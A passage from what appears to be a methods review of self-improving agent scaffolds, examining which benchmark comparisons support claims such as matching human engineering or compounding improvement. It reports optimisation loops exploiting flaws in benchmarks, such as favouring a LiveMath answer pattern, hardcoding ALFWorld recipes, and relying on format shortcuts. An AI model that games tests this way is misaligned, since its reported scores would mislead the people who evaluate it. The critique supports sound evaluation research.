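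A flaw in LiveMath explains its share. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and that option is right every time. All three systems found this pattern and either told the model to favour the option or picked it directly. The test questions have the same flaw, so the trick also raised held-out scores. With the smallest model, Meta-Harness's agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option and 31% of the others.

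On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503, and its success rate on the search games rose from 0% to 100%. The final scaffold contained a table of 47 objects and where to look for them, and fixed recipes such as taking food to the microwave to heat it. It never called the language model, but it still solved 93.3% of the held-out games because they have the same rules and objects as the search games.

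Testing on held-out tasks would therefore not have revealed a problem with this controller, and it is debatable whether the controller is overfitted. A program that wins nearly every unseen game is a good solution to ALFWorld, but it is poor evidence that an agent running Qwen3.5-0.8B improved. The result would be the same with any model, and much of the knowledge in the program probably came from Claude Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues expect such recipes to fail after small changes to the games, though they didn't test this.

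Extra computation mattered most on CREATE, where a model earns points for producing many good and varied answers. The agent Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 calls per question, and the starting agent achieved 49% of the evolved agent's gain when given as much computation. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting agent with extra computation beat the evolved agent.

The remainder G was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged 90% of the gain over five cases. But two of those five agents, for which G was the whole gain, did worse than their starting agents on 50 held-out tasks. G can also include repairs to a weak starting agent. The largest SWE-bench gain, 33.3 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B, came mostly from a change that detects when the scaffold has failed to read the model's command. Any good scaffold needs such a check, and mini-SWE-agent already has one. With Claude Opus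 4.8, AHE gained nothing on this benchmark. A large G therefore rules out two poor explanations for a gain, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent is better than existing ones.

### Twenty calls against one

The least demanding baseline is a single call to the model. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this baseline with multi-agent workflows, which are programs in which several model calls work together on one problem. GPT-5.4 designed and revised the workflows, which called the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano at most 20 times per puzzle. The search produced 28,568 working workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle.

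Cadet and colleagues report that the workflows far outperform one call to the larger GPT-5.4 on some puzzles. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the calculated chance that at least one of 20 calls to GPT-5.4 would be right if the calls were independent and each had the single-call success rate.

| Puzzle | One call to GPT-5.4 | Workflows, average | At least one of 20 calls right, calculated |
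|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from a description | 10.0% | 89.1% | 88% |
| Magic square | 3.3% | 35.9% | 49% |
| Stack permutation | 46.7% | 84.9% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, repeated calls would about equal the workflows on one puzzle and beat them on the other two. The assumptions favor repeated calls. If GPT-5.4 always solves the same tenth of the navigation puzzles, 20 calls will solve no more puzzles than one call. Repeated calls also need a way to pick the right answer, although a model can check a magic square by adding up its rows. GPT-5.4 is a larger model than the workers, so 20 calls to it would probably cost more.

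The one-call comparison shows that small models with many calls and good prompts can outperform a larger model with one call. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the agents working together, because the workflows also had more calls and prompts that GPT-5.4 had revised using their scores. These three puzzles are also not typical, since the workflows average only 17% across all 26 kinds.

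Comparing the workflows with each other is more informative. Workflows that included agents taking turns writing to a shared document solved 23% of the puzzles at a cost of $0.25 per set of 20. Those that included a coordinator directing separate workers solved 16% at almost the same cost, $0.24. This supports the claim that how agents communicate matters, which is what Cadet and colleagues mainly set out to study, but not the claim that several agents are better than one, since both groups have several.

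To test that claim, researchers could run GPT-5.4 mini on the same budget with each simple method: independent attempts with a vote or a self-check, and repeated refinement of one answer. They would have to increase the randomness, because Cadet and colleagues set it to zero, which would make repeated calls return nearly identical answers. The puzzle generator can supply new puzzles that were not used in any search. At the paper's average of $0.0064 per puzzle, running one simple method on a full set of new puzzles would cost about $10.

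## Which comparison supports which conclusion

A comparison supports a conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for the same scores, such as more model calls. Papers on self-improving agents make six main kinds of claim, each with its own alternative explanation.

### Six claims and the least evidence for each

The table orders the claims roughly from weak to strong. The third column gives a comparison that looks adequate but isn't, and the last gives a result that would mislead a reader who relied on it.

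| Claim | Least comparison that supports it | Plausible but insufficient | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop can improve its agent | Starting and discovered agents, same model, held-out tasks | The same two agents on the search tasks | The luckiest of 80 equally good agents scores 61% with a true rate of 45% |
| Self-modification adds something | The same loop and budget with a fixed improver, several runs each | Discovered agent against starting agent | The score doubles, but a fixed improver would also have doubled it |
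| The method beats cheap search | Random sampling, repeated attempts or refinement on the same budget | Discovered agent against one plain attempt | An agent that makes 20 calls beats one that makes a single call |
| The agent matches human engineering | A current hand-designed agent with the same model and equal tuning effort, on held-out tasks, with a narrow margin of error | An old or untuned agent, or a published score from another model | A test on 60 tasks finds no significant difference |
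| The agent exceeds human engineering | The same comparison, with a lead larger than the noise that survives a change of benchmark or format | A lead over one popular agent | The lead depends on how the benchmark lays out its files |
| The improvement feeds on itself | Early and late agents as improvers of the same parents, on equal budgets | A rising curve of best scores | The best score so far can never fall, so the curve rises even if the improver never gets better |

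The claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A loop could get steadily better at improving its agents while all of them remained worse than hand-designed ones. AutoSaddler's lead over SWE-agent is evidence about engineering but not about self-modification.

Parity needs more data than it seems to, because noise works in its favour. A small test rarely finds a significant difference between any two similar agents. To claim that two agents are within three points of each other, researchers need a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if the measured scores are identical. For agents that solve about half their tasks, that takes roughly

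2 × 0.25 / 0.015² ≈ 2,200 attempts

by each agent, or between four and five passes through SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with OpenHands used 200 tasks, so it could not exclude a deficit of ten points.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's two ablations

Two of Zhang and colleagues' controls are ablations, which remove one component of a method and keep the rest. One removes self-modification by having the starting agent write every change, and the other removes the archive.

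| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) | Approximate cost (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |

When the starting agent stayed fixed as the improver, the loop gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-modification accounts for the other 11 and 10 points. A paper that reported only the starting and final scores would have credited self-modification with the whole gain.

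The ablations are a sound way to compare the runs with each other, despite the weak starting agent. All the runs began with that agent, so its score cancels out when one run's gain is subtracted from another's. For the same reason, the ablations don't show how the discovered agent compares with outside agents. If every run had scored ten points lower, the differences between them would be the same, but the discovered agent would be well behind OpenHands instead of level with it.

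Other weaknesses are unrelated to the starting agent. If the SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks each, the 11-point difference is a little over two standard errors. The 10-point difference on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, with a standard error of about 9 points. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot but report no repeats of the ablations, so the variation between ablation runs is unknown.

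The full method also cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver version, even though each run produced 80 new agents. This is probably because more of its agents worked and went on to the larger tests. For the same money, Zhang and colleagues could have run the fixed-improver version twice and kept the better result. They reply that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates, which is reasonable if the cheaper one has stagnated. They report that its gains tapered off quickly, but this is based on one run.

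The ablation also tests only part of self-improvement, because a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes the changes that the agent implements. The 11 points therefore measure how much better the improved agents carried out o1's suggestions. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from doing its own diagnosis, but they didn't test that.

### Would the differences hold from a strong start?

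Write E(s) for the effect of self-modification when the run begins with agent s:

E(s) = score with self-modification from s − score with a fixed improver from s.

Zhang and colleagues measured E for one weak starting agent and found that it was 11 points on SWE-bench. E could be different for a strong starting agent, because the starting agent s is also the fixed improver.

The effect would probably shrink if the run had begun with Anthropic's published scaffold, because the fixed improver would have had string replacement from the first round. In the ablation, an agent with a whole-file editor wrote every change to a growing codebase, and only about a third of the agents it produced could still edit code. The full method soon had agents with string replacement, which wrote the later changes. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from never repairing the improver's editor.

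But the effect could also grow. Once a run has made the easy repairs, further improvements are harder to write, so a more capable improver might matter more. The archive could also become more valuable, because a loop that rarely finds a real improvement loses more when it overwrites one.

The evidence from stronger starting agents is only indirect. In *HarnessX*, a single-session improver did almost as well on GAIA as the elaborate four-stage one. Neither improver modifies itself, so this result is about elaborate improvers in general.

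*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the Live-SWE-agent group) compared five methods of scaffold evolution, including its own. Each method started from the same working scaffold, such as Terminus-2 for coding, and had the same model and number of candidates. The methods scored about the same on held-out tasks from the benchmark used in the search and differed clearly only on other benchmarks. Self-Harness improved every bare agent in its developers' tests but often failed to improve the working agents in Xu and colleagues' tests. The ranking of methods from weak starting agents is therefore a poor guide to their ranking from strong ones.

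A direct test would run two improvers from each of two starting agents, one weak and one strong. Zhang and colleagues have already run both improvers from the weak agent. At their prices, the two runs from the strong agent would cost about $32,000 on SWE-bench. They would cost far less on Polyglot, where testing an agent on 60 tasks with o3-mini costs only $5.

### Whether later agents improve faster

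The strongest claim is that each improvement makes the next one easier. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark will also be better at modifying itself, because changing its own code is a programming task.

Their best evidence is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% with the full method and 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change. With 80 agents in each run, the difference is about two and a half standard errors. But the agents writing the changes worked on different parents in the two runs, and some parents may be easier to modify safely. The share was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, although its agents did modify themselves.

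A fairer test would give the starting agent and the discovered agent the same parents and the same proposed changes, then score the children. With 40 children for each improver, the ten-task check of basic editing would cost about $4,700 at the SWE-bench price, plus the cost of writing the changes. If the discovered agent's children were better, the loop would have produced a better improver. To show that the improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the test with agents from several points in the run and find that each is a better improver than the last.

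A fixed improver's curve also rises quickly and then flattens, because the improver makes the easy repairs first. Showing that improvements compound therefore requires a growing lead over a fixed improver across several runs. Zhang and colleagues' curves show such a lead, but each comes from a single run of an agent that started with a large defect.

### A larger model as the reference

Claims that an optimised scaffold gives a model new abilities need another comparison. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a scaffold can raise a score: elicitation, where the agent succeeds more reliably on tasks it could already solve occasionally, and expansion, where it solves tasks it could not solve before.

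They separated the two by giving every agent 64 or 128 attempts at each test task. If the agent succeeded in c of n attempts, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over all tasks gives pass@k. A task that the agent solved in 4 of 64 attempts adds only 6% of a task to pass@1, but 69% to pass@16 and a whole task to pass@64. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@64 measures how many tasks the agent can solve at all within 64 tries.

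Kim and colleagues optimised scaffolds with Meta-Harness, using Claude Opus 5 to write the edits. They compared the result with the starting scaffold and with a stronger reference, which was usually a larger model in the starting scaffold. The second comparison is practical because a developer who wants a better agent can often pay for a larger model instead.

On LawBench, the agent has to name the criminal charges that apply to a case. The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters, and the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion.

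| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting (reference) | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimised | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt per task, the optimised small model leads the large reference by 16 points. The lead reverses at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model trails by 4 points. That deficit is only four tasks out of 100, so it could be noise, but the loss of the 16-point lead is a clearer result.

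Most of the gain came from elicitation. The starting agent solved 53 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised agent solved 49 of those and seven new ones, and the 49 shared tasks account for 21 of the 25 percentage points it gained at pass@1. The few extra tasks may also be due to luck. When Kim and colleagues had the agent prepare its reference notes once and reuse them, instead of rebuilding them for each repeat, pass@64 was 53%, the same as before optimisation.

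They also divided two interactive benchmarks by difficulty. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one document, and AppWorld has tasks across simulated apps. On both benchmarks, none of the selected scaffolds beat the stronger reference on the hard tasks at any number of attempts. On HotpotQA, all 40 candidate scaffolds from one search, running Qwen3-8B, scored below the larger Qwen3-32B on the hard questions. A further search that emphasised hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% but did not change pass@128.

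The optimised agents solved at most three fewer hard tasks than the reference on each benchmark. The published percentages are consistent with 41 hard questions on HotpotQA, of which the optimised agents solved 29 or 30 within 128 attempts and the reference solved 32. On AppWorld, the percentages are consistent with 63 hard tasks, of which the optimised agents solved 56 to 58. The reference, which was the same model at a higher reasoning setting, solved 58. The starting agent solved 52, so the optimised scaffolds added four to six hard tasks, while the higher setting added six.

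Expansion can therefore happen, as one HotpotQA question shows. To find the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the agent needs an article about George Litto. The starting scaffold repeated the original question as its second search and never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could evidently use the information once the scaffold found it.

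A paper that claims new ability should thus report how many tasks the discovered agent solves that the starting agent never solved in many attempts, and how many it no longer solves. The number of attempts matters because an agent that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6% at 95% confidence. Testing a larger model in the starting scaffold then shows whether the gain exceeds what paying for a larger model would achieve.

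Someone who will run the agent once on a problem doesn't need that evidence. They care about pass@1, and the optimised GPT-OSS-20B is far better for them. Pass@k matters when a program can check many attempts and keep the successes, for example as training data or as a basis for further search.

The scoring rule can also create an apparent gain. On HotpotQA, exact-match scoring marked "Marcy Playground was formed first." wrong because the reference answer was just the band's name. Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B under this rule, so Kim and colleagues changed how they judged answers. A loop that only taught its agent to answer in fewer words could gain many points under exact match.

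### Benchmarks that fix the start and the test

If each team chooses its own starting agent and tasks, readers have to work out how much room for improvement each run had. Some newer benchmarks specify both in advance.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the model that edits the scaffold and keeps the starting scaffold, the model that runs in it, the search budget and the held-out tasks fixed. The starting scaffold has only a shell and a tool for submitting the final answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs the tasks. The editing model has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, with feedback from 160 tasks. The final scaffold is then tested on 448 held-out tasks in web search and expert questions, office work, and general assistance.

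| Scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of nine models | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Hand-built, one scaffold per area | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The overall scores are consistent with a weighted average of 40% search, 40% office work and 20% general tasks. With those weights, search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. The starting scaffold had no dedicated web tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol built tools to search the web and read pages. The gain therefore came largely from fixing a weak start, but the hand-built scaffolds in the table make this easy to see, because the run closed 93% of the gap to them and did not pass them.

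Huang and colleagues describe the general tasks as a case where evolved scaffolds beat hand-built ones. The scores there were 59.4 and 56.3, a difference of two tasks out of 64. They ran each experiment once, so the order of the top few entries is also uncertain.

*Evo-Bench* deliberately chose tasks that increase the gains. It ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks, dropped tasks on which better scaffolds did not score higher, and favoured those that separated good scaffolds from bad ones most clearly. This suits a benchmark that ranks improvers, but it also means that a 16.6-point gain on *Evo-Bench* probably overstates what the same edits would add on ordinary tasks.

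The benchmark measures how well a model improves a scaffold, which is not quite self-improvement because the editing model works in its own fixed scaffold, so its edits never make it a better editor. The closest case to self-improvement used GLM-5.2 both to edit the scaffold and to run the tasks, and the score rose from 38.0 to 48.4. A higher overall score can hide a large loss in one area. When Qwen3.7-Max edited the scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

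*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts 15 of its 25 tasks from working agents. Ten of these ask a coding agent to add features to an existing agent, and the other five, the optimisation tasks, ask it to raise an agent's score. The paper describes a related benchmark, AIE-Bench, that also fixes the scaffold, the number of trials and the parts that an improving agent may change. In the *AgentSWE* optimisation tasks, the coding agent receives a working starter agent, some development cases and a goal such as a higher score on Terminal-Bench. Once it finishes, the researchers freeze the submission that scored best on the development cases and run it on held-out cases. All the agents use the same model in this final run, so only the scaffolds differ.

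The result is the normalised gain with a ceiling of 100%, which is how much of the gap between the starter agent's score and a perfect score the coding agent closes. None of the five coding agents closed more than 5% of the gap on average, and only 13 of the 25 runs beat their starter agent, about what one would expect if the edits made no difference. On the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's run on *Evo-Bench* closed 24%. The tasks and budgets differ, but this fits the pattern of large gains when starting from bare scaffolds and small gains when starting from working agents.

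*AgentSWE* also shows why the first claim in the table needs held-out tasks. In the ten tasks without a starter agent, the coding agent builds a complete agent from a written description and can test it on two example cases. Runs that scored 90 or above on those examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. A high score on so few examples is almost no evidence of how well the finished agent performs.

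### Shortcuts that survive held-out tasks

Held-out tasks can detect an agent that has memorised answers, but they usually share a format with the search tasks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts that depend on this shared format. One of its benchmarks, OfficeQA, has questions about US Treasury documents, in which a table directly follows 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars". A scaffold that makes the model look just above each table for the unit will also do well on unseen questions, but may fail on documents that put the unit elsewhere.

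To detect such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues change the format and keep the questions, answers and evidence the same. They compare gains over the starting scaffold, because the change can lower that scaffold's score as well:

gain on the released benchmark = gain that survives the change + gain that depends on the format.

Syn-Ledger is a synthetic benchmark built with known shortcuts that can be removed. HarnessEvolve, an existing method that already checks its edits on held-out tasks, gained 11.7 points over the starting scaffold on 208 unseen tasks. With the shortcuts removed, the gain was 3.0 points and no longer significant, so about three quarters of the original gain had depended on the shortcuts.

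Their own method, CHASE, uses a second agent to look for format changes that would eliminate the current scaffold's gain, and rejects scaffolds that depend too much on the original format. CHASE gained less on the released version of Syn-Ledger (5.3 points) but gained 23.1 points with the shortcuts removed.

The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. On 49 OfficeQA questions, an early scaffold from CHASE led the starting one by 8.2 points, but trailed it by 5.1 after a change in how search results appeared. On SWE-Bench Pro, a change to the layout of problem reports and tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, while CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4. That test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, and each score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The test also favours CHASE, which had already selected its scaffold to withstand the same change.

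A gain that depends on a benchmark's format can still be useful. A company whose documents all have the same layout benefits from a scaffold that exploits that layout. But such a gain can't support a claim that the agent has become better at reading documents in general, or that it exceeds human engineering outside that benchmark.

Testing on other benchmarks is a second check. Kim and colleagues tested the scaffold behind the LawBench result on three new classification datasets, with fresh examples from each. At 64 attempts, its solve rate was 6 to 11 points lower than the starting scaffold's. One of its prompt templates allowed several labels per answer, which suits legal cases with several charges, but a dataset of banking queries required exactly one.

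In contrast, Xia and colleagues report that the scaffolds from their method, *RRSI*, improved on all five benchmarks not used in the search, by 1.8 to 4.7 points (the abstract gives 4.3 as the largest gain). Their method rejects edits that mention details of the search benchmark, limits how many changes a candidate can combine, and allows extra computation only when the improvement justifies it. They also score the unchanged starting scaffold several times before the search to learn how much its score varies by chance, which any team could do with few extra resources.

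### What a first demonstration owes its readers

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how many of these comparisons the first paper on a new method needs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that expensive early demonstrations are worthwhile, and they compare their system's costs with those of the first large language models. They designed the starting agent to make self-improvement clear, included the much cheaper Polyglot benchmark, and promised to release all their code and logs. One sound example is enough to show that something is possible. Requiring a fully tuned reference agent in every such paper would make the experiments cost about twice as much, and fewer university groups could afford them.

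The stricter view is based on how readers use the numbers. The paper's abstract gives the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% without mentioning that the starting agent was deliberately simple, and later papers and news reports repeat such figures without the details. The MovieLens baselines spread similarly through the recommender-system literature. The paper also claims more than that self-improvement is possible when it says that the method matches the state of the art without human intervention. Huang and colleagues make a related complaint that existing evaluations don't separate better scaffolds from stronger models or prevent overfitting to particular tasks.

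How leniently to judge a first demonstration depends on what is new in it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier systems that rewrite their own code, including two from 2024, and say that theirs differs mainly in its open-ended archive. The evidence for the archive comes from comparing versions of their own system. The full method beat both a run without an archive and a run that always built on its best agent. The latter run reached 30.0% on Polyglot. These comparisons don't need a hand-designed agent, but they do need repeated runs, which are affordable on a benchmark like Polyglot.

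Claims to match human engineering were not new, so this one should meet the usual standard. At Zhang and colleagues' prices, testing one more public scaffold, such as Anthropic's, on the same 200 tasks would have cost about $1,200, or 5% of the main run's cost. That test would have shown that a simple two-tool agent with the same model already scored about as high as the discovered one. A first paper that doesn't claim parity can fairly leave a fully tuned reference to later work.
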